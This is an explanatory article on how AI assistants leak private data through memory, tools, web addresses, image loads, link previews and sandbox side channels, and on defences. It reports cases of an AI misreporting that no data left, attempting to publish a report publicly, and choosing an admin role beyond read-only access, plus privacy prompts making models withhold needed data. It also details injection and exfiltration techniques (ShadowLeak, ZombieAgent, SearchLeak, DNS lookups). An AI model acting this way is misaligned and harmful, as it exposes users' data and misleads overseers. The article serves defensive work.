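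Some products share memory between users on purpose, for example within a team. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) argues that safe sharing depends on keeping each person's private content out of any memory open to others, and describes a way to test for leaks. The researchers plant private facts in neutrally named files, such as a half-completed loan application, in an agent's workspace. They check whether the facts appear in the material passed to the memory writer, in the user's own memory or in another user's memory. They take the privacy labels from each user's survey answers because people disagree about which facts are private, so a single rule for a whole team would get some members' preferences wrong.

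### Tools can receive what isolation protects

Isolation determines whose records enter the context window, but the model can still send those records elsewhere. When an assistant books a medical appointment, for instance, it may copy health details from memory into its request to the booking service. Gao and colleagues tested how much a malicious tool could collect this way from a user whose memory was properly isolated.

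In the main test, the user's store held 200 records from conversations between patients and doctors, and *k* was 3. After the user made 200 requests that called the tool, the tool had obtained 80.0% of the records when the assistant ran on GPT-5-mini, 75.5% on Gemini-2.5-pro and 69.0% on Deepseek-chat. It obtained less, between 45.5% and 57.5%, from a store of everyday personal conversations.

Those figures assume a tool that the user needs constantly, such as web search. In a more realistic test, the user called the tool only 20 times, each time in a new session, and then asked unrelated questions. The tool still obtained 47.0% of the medical records with GPT-5-mini. A single call yielded 14.0%. This rose to 76.5% if the tool could also plant an instruction in long-term memory and the user then asked 200 routine questions.

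Gao and colleagues also ran the attack on Dify and Coze, two platforms for building agents, with Mem0 as the memory. They used their own test data in separate instances, so no real user was at risk. The extraction rate ranged from 29.5% to 67.5% across the six combinations of platform and scenario, and exceeded 50% in three of them. A tool that requires users to sign in can also read the user's identity from the access token and attach a name to each stolen record.

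During the attack, the assistant properly answered only 61.5% of the user's questions in the main test with GPT-5-mini, so a sudden rise in failed requests after someone installs a tool is worth investigating.

In that test, a second model that screened the tool's replies for injections reduced the extraction rate from 80.0% to 54.0%. A system prompt that prohibited sending private data reduced it to 32.5%. Both defences depend on how a model interprets text, and an attacker can keep revising the text until it gets through.

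Gao and colleagues recommend extending isolation to tools, with the platform labelling records by sensitivity and giving each tool only the records it is authorised to receive. They did not test this, but it addresses the cause more directly, because a tool's reply can steer the memory search. If a weather service's reply could retrieve only records that the service may see, the medical records would not enter the context window during that search. Records already in the context window from an earlier search would need the same restriction.

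### How leakage differs between channels

In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how easily private text leaks at different points in an agent. They adapted the two agents from the MEXTRA study and built two small systems, one that answers from retrieved documents and one that calls a tool. They ran 30 attack queries on each of these four systems with five models, and repeated the experiment five times. The ranges in the table show how results varied between models.

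| Where the private text came out | Attempts that leaked something | Attempts that leaked everything retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the two agents with memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Requests sent to a tool | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Tool requests leaked something in 27% of attempts with MiniMax-M2.7 and in all attempts with DeepSeek, so an operator who changes the model should repeat the test. The tests used controlled systems with as few as five documents, so the percentages are better evidence of differences between channels than of leak rates in any commercial product.

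When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to extract data and left the ordinary task in place, leakage through the tool system fell to between 0% and 7%. A test that uses only normal requests would therefore miss most of this risk. The researchers also read 200 outputs by hand and found private information in 100 of them. In 12 of those 100, the model had reworded the information, and a check for exact matches missed it. An outbound filter that looks for verbatim copies of stored records would also miss reworded information.

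### Sending tools only what they need

Assistants also send too much private information to tools that aren't malicious. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, on 20 everyday requests. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained at least one private detail that the tool did not need. In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the assistant sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer centre when the city would have been enough. Explicit privacy instructions reduced the rate to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama.

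These rates are far higher than the 0–7% that Huang and colleagues found with ordinary tasks. This is likely because the requests in Li and Xu's study contained personal details from the start, and any unnecessary detail in a call counted as a leak.

Newer models have the same problem. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) tested four models from 2026 on 120 synthetic tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, and measured how often an assistant sent values that it should have withheld or asked the user about. The rate was 84% on standard tasks and 76% on tasks with stricter privacy limits. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced both rates to about 4%, but the models then also withheld information the tools needed and completed only 75% and 69% of the tasks, compared with about 97% before.

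ArguShield is software that intercepts each tool call and checks where each value in it came from, whether the task needs it and whether this recipient should have it. It then applies a fixed rule to send the value, hold it until the user approves, or remove it. In a hotel booking, it might send the dates immediately, hold a phone number from the user's profile for approval and remove an unneeded home address. Unauthorised release fell to 9% on standard tasks and 6% on the stricter ones, and task success stayed at 97%.

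That success rate assumes that users approve every value the task requires. If they refuse every request, the rate falls to about 93%. The software asked about roughly a fifth of the values, and real users might start approving such requests without reading them. Most of the remaining leaks were minor. On standard tasks, the software wrongly released 2% of the protected medical, financial and similarly sensitive values, but 55% of the protected preferences, scheduling details and other context.

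Li and Xu's software rewrites values where it can. It reduces a street address to a city, rounds coordinates, replaces a revealing calendar title with a generic one and deletes optional fields that contain private data. Li and Xu score each unnecessary detail by its sensitivity and by how far the user can trust the recipient. Rewriting reduced the total score by 81–92% across 307 live calls, and the calls remained valid for their tasks. However, the default detector recognised only about 43% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. A slower language-analysis component raised that to 74%.

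Neither study tested a tool that was trying to steal data, and Li and Xu exclude prompt injection. A malicious developer could write a tool description that lists the user's medical history as a required field. The operator should therefore decide which fields a tool may receive, regardless of what the tool requests. Loosely defined text fields need particular attention because they can hold almost anything. Fu and Fu cite a survey of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs, about 37% of which had at least one such field, for example "notes" or "context".

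### Placeholders and smaller retrievals

Another approach keeps sensitive values away from the model. Software on the user's device replaces each value with a typed label, such as "phone number 1", and restores the original after the model has finished. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing systems that work this way. If an injection hijacks the model, the attacker gets only the label, unless the software restores the value in a request to the attacker.

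Placeholders work well for values the model only has to pass along, but badly for values that should influence the answer, because a model cannot plan meals around a health condition it cannot identify. The label may also reveal that a condition exists, and any value the detector misses stays in plain text.

Operators can also lower *k*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories and tried to extract them from an assistant running on Gemma 3 12B. When the memory stored the original messages, raising *k* from 1 to 6 increased the share of personal questions the assistant answered correctly from 46% to 66%, but it also increased the extraction rate from 47% to about 90%. A low *k* therefore makes the assistant less useful and still leaves many secrets exposed. Gao and colleagues similarly extracted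 about 60% of records at a *k* of 2 and 90.5% at 6. Because *k* only limits how many records each search returns, and an attacker can cause more searches, an operator should also limit how many different records a single task can retrieve.

Chen and colleagues got better results by storing short lists of key facts instead of the original messages. Averaged over the values of *k*, the extraction rate fell from 73% to 29%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 57% to 52%. But the codes were random strings, which a summariser that extracts key personal facts is likely to drop, while it would probably keep a diagnosis. The result is good evidence that summaries protect passwords and tokens pasted into a chat, but weak evidence that they protect health information.

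### Facts that emerge from many answers

Even when individual values are removed or hidden, someone can still work out a fact that the assistant never stated. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests six memory systems on 288 synthetic cases in which a sensitive fact follows only from combining records from several sessions. The researchers found that the risk depended more on how the details in the memories connected than on which details were there. Sensitivity labels on individual records could miss such a fact because each record may look harmless on its own.

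Kim and colleagues address a related problem, in which an outside app learns about the user from a long series of answers. Their example is a meal-planning app that consults the user's assistant. The app cannot read the assistant's memory or ask whether the user has diabetes, but it can see the advice. It can infer very little from one low-sugar recipe but a good deal from a month of them.

Their system, DP-MemView, uses differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on a protected piece of data. The operator first chooses the attributes to protect, such as type 2 diabetes, and lists every memory position that could suggest each one. For diabetes, these positions might hold a diagnosis, a prescription and a shopping list. Two stores are *adjacent* for diabetes if they have the same layout and differ only in those positions. One store, M, might show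 that the user has diabetes, while the other, M′, has neutral entries in the same places.

The guarantee is that the app would see nearly the same thing from either store. For any set O of possible transcripts,

Pr[transcript in O | M] ≤ e^B × Pr[transcript in O | M′]

and the same holds with M and M′ exchanged. B is the privacy budget for that attribute. At B = 0 the two stores would produce identical behaviour, and a larger B allows more difference. The limit applies to the whole interaction, even if the app chooses each question on the basis of earlier answers.

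#### How DP-MemView stays within the budget

The model that writes the answers never sees the memory. Trusted software reads it and selects a *view*, a general instruction about how to answer, from a fixed public list. The list for food might include blood-sugar-conscious advice, low-cost advice and a generic option. The software gives each view a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the question and the memory. It then picks one at random, with better views more likely:

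Pr[view v] is proportional to exp(ε × u(v) / 2Δ)

In this formula, u(v) is the view's score, ε limits the privacy loss from the choice, and Δ is an upper limit on how much a score can differ between adjacent stores. This is the exponential mechanism, a standard method in differential privacy. Replacing M with M′ changes each view's weight, and the sum of all the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any view changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

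The choice is quite random in practice. In the main tests of the version that uses its budget as it goes, ε was 2/3 and Δ was 0.6, so a view with a perfect score was only about 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of zero.

Privacy loss adds up over successive choices, so the software keeps a running total for each attribute. When it reads a memory position, it adds ε to the total for every attribute that the position could reveal. A note about cheap, low-sugar meals might count towards both diabetes and debt. Before each choice, the software checks whether adding ε would take any of those totals above B. If so, it uses the generic view instead, which adds nothing to the totals because it does not depend on the memory.

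Suppose the company behind the meal-planning app thinks there is a 10% chance that Dana has diabetes, and B is 1. The odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The answers the company sees can multiply those odds by at most e, about 2.718, which gives 0.302, or a probability of 0.302 / 1.302, about 23%. Answers that point the other way could lower the estimate only to about 4%. The upper limit rises to 45% with B = 2, the value in the main tests, and to 99.7% with B = 8.

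An operator therefore has to be careful about refilling the budget. If the operator set B to 1 and reset the ledger every month, the app could use a total budget of 8 in eight months.

#### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee covers only the memory positions on the operator's list. For example, if a note about glucose test strips is missing from the diabetes list, the guarantee does not cover what that note reveals.

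The positions the software reads must also not depend on the memory's contents. This rules out ordinary vector search, which selects records by their content. Kim and colleagues state that such a search would need its own privacy protection, with any privacy loss recorded in the same ledgers. Adding DP-MemView to an assistant that uses ordinary vector search would therefore not provide the guarantee unless the search was also changed.

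The scores and raw memory must stay inside the trusted software, and error messages and other visible signals must not depend on the memory. In one test, exposing only the highest score let a classifier tell adjacent stores apart almost perfectly. In another, the ledger counted only one of the attributes that each read affected, so it recorded a privacy loss of 2.0 when the true loss was 4.0.

#### The cost in quality

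Kim and colleagues tested the system on 320 pairs of synthetic stores, covering diabetes, pregnancy, severe debt and recent job loss. A classifier used 16 answers to predict which store of a pair had produced them. Its performance is given as an AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of three small models they used, with B = 2. "Justified personalisation" measures how well the answers served users who had the attribute, and "unjustified personalisation" measures how far users without the attribute received advice meant for those with it.

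| What the model received | AUC | Justified personalisation | Unjustified personalisation | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 | 0.877 |
| Raw memory | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 | 0.775 |
| Memory with placeholders | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.109 | 0.846 |
| Only memory relevant to the task | 0.832 | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.772 |
| Raw memory, with sensitive phrases deleted from answers | 0.793 | 0.517 | 0.136 | 0.786 |
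| DP-MemView, fixed cost per choice | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 | 0.877 |
| DP-MemView, budget spread over planned choices | 0.476 | 0.559 | 0.175 | 0.877 |

Limiting the memory to what the task needed barely reduced the AUC, because the relevant records were the ones that revealed the attribute. Deleting sensitive phrases from the answers did not help much either, because the advice itself revealed the attribute.

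Compared with raw memory, DP-MemView appears to lose almost no usefulness, and its overall quality is higher. This may be partly because small models use raw memory poorly, so a larger model could show a bigger loss. A better comparison is with a version that kept the views and the ledger but always chose the highest-scoring view. In that version, justified personalisation rose from 0.506 to 0.597 and unjustified personalisation fell from 0.119 to 0.047, but the AUC rose to 0.754. The random choice therefore improved privacy but made the advice noticeably less accurate.

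Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If the app cannot tell whether Dana has diabetes, the assistant cannot give her very different advice from what it would give someone without diabetes. An operator might accept that for meal suggestions but not for medication. DP-MemView also cannot supply specific facts, because a view contains only general guidance. A pharmacy needs the actual prescription, so for requests like that, each field must still be checked before it is sent.

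## Blocking leaks through links, images and previews

Limiting what each tool receives does little good if the assistant can write the same information into a web address. An address can contain extra text, and whoever runs the site can read the full address in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attacker who tricks a model into requesting an address on the attacker's site with private data in it. The theft is complete when the request arrives, even if the site sends nothing back. Most web servers accept addresses several thousand characters long, so one request can carry a page of a transcript.

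### Requests that need no click

If an assistant only displays such a link, the data leaks only when the user clicks it. An image needs no click because the app requests the image's address as soon as it displays the reply. Willison, in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes Roman Samoilenko's early demonstration, which leaked chat data from ChatGPT through a one-pixel image.

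Messaging apps create a similar problem with ordinary links. Slack, Discord and Telegram fetch links that appear in a conversation to show a title and thumbnail. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that a hijacked chatbot can post a link containing private data, which the app then sends to the attacker when it fetches the preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent often used through messaging apps, is vulnerable to this by default on Telegram. The request typically comes from the messaging company's servers, so a filter on the user's network would not catch it.

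OpenClaw has a setting that turns off link previews in Telegram, and an app that posts to Slack can mark its messages so that Slack does not preview their links. Operators should use these settings before they give a chat-based assistant access to private history. Address checks in the assistant's own app do not protect against leaks through these previews, because a different company's app displays the message.

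### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

A developer can tell the model not to put private data in addresses, but would have trouble knowing in advance which sensible-looking wording would work. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested confidentiality instructions on agents that held a secret, read untrusted text and could use tools. A policy that prohibited disclosure "in any form" reduced leakage from 31.9% to zero. With another policy, which listed specific prohibited behaviours but left out the general clause, leakage was 48.8%. The attacks failed in all 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, although the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it through OpenAI's developer interface. The paper does not attribute the difference to any particular safeguard.

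Vendors have therefore added rules outside the model that determine which addresses the software may request.

### Content security policy

Microsoft introduced one of the first such rules. After Rehberger reported the image leak in Bing Chat, then Microsoft's assistant, the company used a content security policy to stop most images from loading in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. A content security policy is a list, sent with a website's pages, of the sources from which the browser may load images, scripts and other content. The browser blocks content from any other source, regardless of what the model writes.

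The policy fails if an attacker can receive data through a domain on the list. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes two such cases. The email app Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can record data sent in a web address, so an injected email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's form. Superhuman issued a fix. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about a company's sales leads. Salesforce corrected its list and added a rule to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

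Microsoft's own list failed in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. As in Varonis' earlier Copilot attacks, the user clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and Copilot ran the prompt inside it. Copilot then searched the user's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which could contain a login code, into an image address.

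Two defences should have stopped the image from loading. Copilot converted image code in its replies to harmless text, but only after it had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the reply as it arrived, had already requested the image. The content security policy would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, which has a feature for searching by image. Bing's servers, which the policy did not control, fetched the picture from an address included in the browser's request. That address led to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text.

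The attack could also reach calendar entries and any SharePoint or OneDrive files the user could open. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of active exploitation. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it and reviewing the list for any domain that fetches addresses supplied by users. This review is easy to neglect because a large company's domain may offer hundreds of features, any of which could forward a request.

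### OpenAI's url_safe check

OpenAI added its own check, called url_safe, in December 2023. When a link or image appeared in a chat, the app sent the URL to OpenAI's servers to check whether it was safe. OpenAI did not publish the rules, so researchers worked them out by testing.

Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* found that the check accepted a plain domain name with nothing after it, but usually rejected subdomains, the optional part in front of the name. Imperva thinks this was because an attacker can easily put data in a subdomain. The check made exceptions for some large sites. It accepted any subdomain of google.com, and on openai.com it also accepted any path or added data.

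These exceptions caused problems because many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains how the company got its own images past the check. OpenAI always allowed bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to the listed site. Once Bing had indexed Tenable's site, the site's Bing link passed the check and ChatGPT loaded the image. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed it when Tenable published its advisory.

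A trusted domain can also host content for strangers. In Rehberger's 2025 theft of chat history, the domain was windows.net, where customers of Microsoft's cloud service can rent storage. A filter that checks only the domain cannot distinguish Microsoft's own pages from storage rented by an attacker. Embrace The Red describes a second such domain, apache.org, whose logs Rehberger could inspect. OpenAI tightened url_safe around August 2025, which stopped the attacks Rehberger had published.

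### Requests from the provider's servers

Microsoft's policy and url_safe both dealt with content that the user's app displayed. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a 2025 attack that displayed nothing. It used ChatGPT's deep research mode, which spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. The user had connected Gmail and asked for research based on the day's emails, one of which came from the attacker. After reading it, the agent found an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox and sent them in a web request.

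The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's network filters and browser policies could not detect it. Radware, a security company, found no restriction comparable to url_safe on the addresses the agent could open. The model refused Radware's first, direct attempts. The final version presented the request as a routine staffing task and disguised the data so the software handling the request did not recognise it. This version worked in every repeated test. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

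OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer attach private data to the end. *ZombieAgent* describes how Radware got around this rule. The attacker's email supplied a list of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT opened them unaltered in an order that spelled out the stolen text. The data came from connected services such as Gmail, and Radware says the attacks could also reach chat history and memories.

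ZombieAgent also bypassed a rule about the order of actions. To keep an injected email from planting a memory, the rule stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after it had used a connector. But ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware used a shared file to plant a memory that made ChatGPT consult the attacker's email before answering each message. Another rule barred ChatGPT from opening attackers' addresses stored in memory, but these addresses came from the email. Anyone relying on a rule about the order of actions should test it in both orders.

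Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware does not say what the fix changed.

### Loading only addresses that are already public

In January 2026 OpenAI described a stricter rule, under which ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. The crawler finds pages as a search engine does and has no access to conversations or accounts. If an assistant writes Dana's blood sugar result into an address, the crawler will almost certainly not have recorded that address, so the software will not load it automatically. The assistant then has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

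Checking the whole address deals with the main weakness of trusted-domain lists. In SearchLeak, the Bing address contained the subject line of a private email. A check on the domain accepted it, but a check on the whole address would have found no match. A strict list of sites would also cause frequent warnings, which OpenAI wanted to avoid because people learn to click through them. The remaining warnings still matter, because a user who opens one unverified link can release as much text as the address will hold.

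OpenAI says the rule is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address itself. A public page may still contain false information or an injection, or try to deceive the user. According to Embrace The Red, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, OpenAI's technical paper on the rule, also acknowledges that an attacker can still leak data by assigning a different public page to each letter, as ZombieAgent did. The attacker's pages now have to be in OpenAI's index beforehand, but Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has the 36 pages needed for the letters and digits. He also believes that ChatGPT treats an address the user has typed as safe for the rest of the session.

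Anthropic's rule for Claude had a similar weakness. Claude could not build new addresses, but it could open those supplied by the user, returned by its search tool or linked from a page it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited this with a website that led Claude from link to link, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer one letter at a time. Paul's site could create its pages as Claude moved through them, so he did not have to wait for a crawler. Anthropic said it already knew of the flaw, and it closed the channel by stopping Claude from following links found on fetched pages. An attacker whose pages appear in Claude's search results would presumably still have some choice of addresses, though a much smaller one.

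Developers who build on Claude have to consider where the permitted addresses come from. Willison (2025) observes in *Claude API* that the developer version of the fetch tool accepted any address in a user message. Many applications insert outside text, such as an email, into that message, so an attacker's address in that text counts as one the user supplied.

### How much the remaining channel can carry

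If the assistant can choose among N permitted addresses, each request conveys at most log₂(N) bits. With two addresses, a request can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a user has diabetes. With 4,096 addresses, it can convey up to 12 bits.

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it holds about 19.9 bits. A text of 2,000 characters, each any of 36 letters and digits, holds 2,000 × log₂(36), or about 10,340 bits. Dividing either total by the number of bits each request carries gives the minimum number of requests needed to leak the data.

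| Permitted addresses | Bits per request | Requests for a six-digit code | Requests for 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 10,340 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 4,096 | 12.0 | 2 | 862 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 | 519 |

The rule forces an attacker to make hundreds of requests to take the 2,000 characters, which could otherwise be taken in one. Lengthening the list of addresses from 4,096 to a million reduces the number of requests by only 40%. The rule therefore makes it much harder to copy a long chat history, but does little to prevent the theft of a login code, a diagnosis or the name of an employer.

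The figures for long text assume that all 36 characters are equally likely. Real prose is more predictable, so it takes fewer bits to encode. If each address stood for a common word, 2,000 characters of English would need roughly 350 requests. An attacker can also learn a little from the timing of requests, or from the absence of one. But the model would have to follow a long list matching addresses to text without making mistakes, so a real attack would be less efficient than calculated.

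### Request limits, caching and repeat visits

An operator can further reduce how much data leaks through this channel by limiting the number of requests. Anthropic's fetch tool lets developers set a maximum, and the example Willison quotes sets it to five. With 4,096 permitted addresses, five requests can convey 60 bits, enough for 11 random characters or three six-digit codes. A limit of five would stop bulk theft in a single task but would not protect short secrets.

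The period a limit covers is as important as the number of requests it allows. If an attacker plants a memory that triggers five requests every time the user sends a message, the attacker could collect about 1,160 characters after 100 messages. The operator should therefore also count requests over days and across sessions.

A very low limit on the total number of pages the assistant can open would make research features useless, since they have to open many. It may be better to limit the number of different pages it can open on any one unfamiliar site. An attack that uses a list of addresses needs hundreds of pages from the same small website, which ordinary research seldom does. The attacker could spread the list over several domains, but would have to set up each one and get its pages indexed.

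Embrace The Red suggests two other measures: preventing the assistant from opening the same address twice in a session, or caching each page for at least a few minutes so that repeat requests don't reach the attacker's server. Either measure works well if the attacker has few pages. If the attacker has 36 addresses and the assistant can open each only once, a session can leak at most about 138 bits, or 26 random characters. If the attacker also can't tell the order of the requests, the limit falls to 36 bits (one per page, visited or not), which is still enough for a six-digit code.

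A ban on repeat visits achieves very little against a large set of pages. With 4,096 addresses, it raises the minimum for the 2,000-character text from 862 requests to 874. ZombieAgent could also avoid repeats, because Radware supplied separate addresses for each position in the text so that it could recover the right order. But that method would need 72,000 addresses for 2,000 characters. Under the public-index rule, all of them would have to be in the index in advance, and the crawler's operator could look for thousands of nearly identical pages on one site.

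Caching gives much stronger protection if the assistant can read *only* pages stored before the session began. The attacker's server then receives no request, and the size of the list does not matter. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts browsing in this way, so the assistant cannot retrieve current information. That restriction may be reasonable for an assistant that holds medical records or login codes, at least in sessions that also contain outside text.

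### Finding everything that loads an address

Even a good check protects only the software that uses it. Rehberger considers this the last remaining practical risk of OpenAI's rule, because a developer who does not know about the check may build a feature without it. SpAIware exploited software that lacked such a check.

Staff tools can also leak data by loading images in an assistant's replies. PromptArmor describes an app that detected a malicious reply and blocked it from the user. A developer then opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, which loaded the reply's image and sent the data to the attacker. Log viewers, review tools and support dashboards should show an assistant's replies as plain text and load no external content.

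Images in an email can leak data even when the email goes only to the user. In May 2026 Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and that these messages could contain outside images that loaded when the user opened them. OneDrive can create download links that require no login, and an injection could leak those links through the images, allowing the attacker to download the files.

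Web previews of code can also load addresses. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a flaw, since patched, in ChatGPT's HTML preview that let chat data out even with Lockdown Mode on. Operators should therefore include previews in their list of components, along with every app, messaging integration, email feature, browsing tool and staff dashboard that can display the assistant's output or make a request on its behalf. Each should either use the same address check or have no access to the outside network.

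## Blocking leaks through code sandboxes, tools and connected apps

Cutting a component off from the outside network is difficult. A code sandbox that cannot open web pages may still depend on other services that forward data. An assistant with access to email or files can also send data out through features its user wanted.

### Ways out of a sandbox without web access

ChatGPT runs Python code in a sandbox that OpenAI designed to make no direct requests to the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the sandbox blocked ordinary web requests but could still look up domain names. A lookup is a request to DNS, the internet's naming system, for the numeric address behind a name such as example.com. Servers forward the request until it reaches one that the domain's owner controls, so the owner sees the requested name. If a hijacked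 assistant puts private text in that name, the owner receives the text even though the sandbox never connects to the owner's server.

The attack began when a user pasted in a malicious prompt, perhaps one that a website advertised as a productivity trick, or used a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions. From then on, every message and uploaded file in the conversation could leak. Check Point built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor and gave it a PDF of lab results. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. A slow channel was enough because the model had already extracted the valuable information from the file.

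The channel also worked in the other direction, so an attacker could bypass the model's safety checks and run commands inside the sandbox. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

ChatGPT never asked the user to approve the transfer, and when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, it answered no. According to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as unable to send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as a transfer. Approval prompts give no protection when neither the model nor the app recognises a channel as a way to send data out, and an assistant's own account of where data went cannot be relied on as evidence.

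In September 2026 Check Point Research disclosed another way to get data out of a sandbox, through the service that delivered software packages. OpenAI ran this service internally so that sandboxes could install software without internet access, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Sandboxes belonging to different accounts could not contact each other directly, but any of them could attach text to items stored in the package service and read what the others had written there.

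An attacker could therefore leave a command in the package service and collect the result there. The victim first had to paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation or use a malicious custom GPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). After that, when the victim sent a single ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, fetched and carried out the command. In the demonstration, it retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. OpenAI has since shut down the package service.

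Stealing the email required no server outside OpenAI, so a filter or log at the network's edge would probably have missed the theft. Separating users' memories would not have helped either, because the victim's own assistant read the mailbox with the victim's permission.

An operator should therefore list every service that code in the sandbox can reach, including name lookup, package delivery, file storage, clock synchronisation and crash reporting. For each service, the operator needs to know whether the code can write anything to it, even a file name or a label, and who can read what it writes. A sandbox that needs no internet access can resolve a short, fixed list of names locally and refuse all others. A package service can be read-only, or each account can have its own copy.

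### Ordinary tools as outbound channels

An attacker does not need a hidden channel if the assistant can send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible-looking message containing sensitive data. The operator cannot close this channel without removing email.

Other tools have the same problem in less obvious forms. If an assistant adds a paragraph to a shared document, everyone with access can read it, including people who join later. A calendar invitation sends its description to every guest. Uploading code may be routine for a private repository but a serious leak for a public one. Even permission to read the web can be enough to publish something. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

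These leaks can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

OpenAI advises workspace administrators that read actions in a trusted connected app carry a lower risk of sending data out, although they can still supply the data an attacker wants. Write actions are riskier, and OpenAI advises against them, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. By this test, posting to a private notebook may be acceptable, but posting to a company-wide channel with outside guests is not, even if both belong to the same app.

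### Approval prompts, permissions and destination lists

Many assistants ask the user before they act. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment, without knowing which part of their behaviour was being studied. At one point the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

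The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user would. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. People do seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about the quality of the plan rather than safety.

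Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested it with synthetic attacks that included data theft. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than this test did, so the classifier may be a clear improvement for most users. Because it relies on a model's judgement, a persistent attacker may still get past it.

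**Narrow permissions** work even if nobody is paying attention. An assistant that can read email and save drafts, but has no permission to send, cannot email a chat history to a stranger. The operator has to set these limits for each action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions are authorised there.

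Permissions tend to grow. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. The assistant shouldn't choose its own permissions. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

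**Destination lists** restrict where data can go, for instance by allowing email only to colleagues or code uploads only to the company's own repositories. Auto mode now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before code goes there. A list of trusted domains can't separate public repositories from private ones on GitHub, because both are under the same domain.

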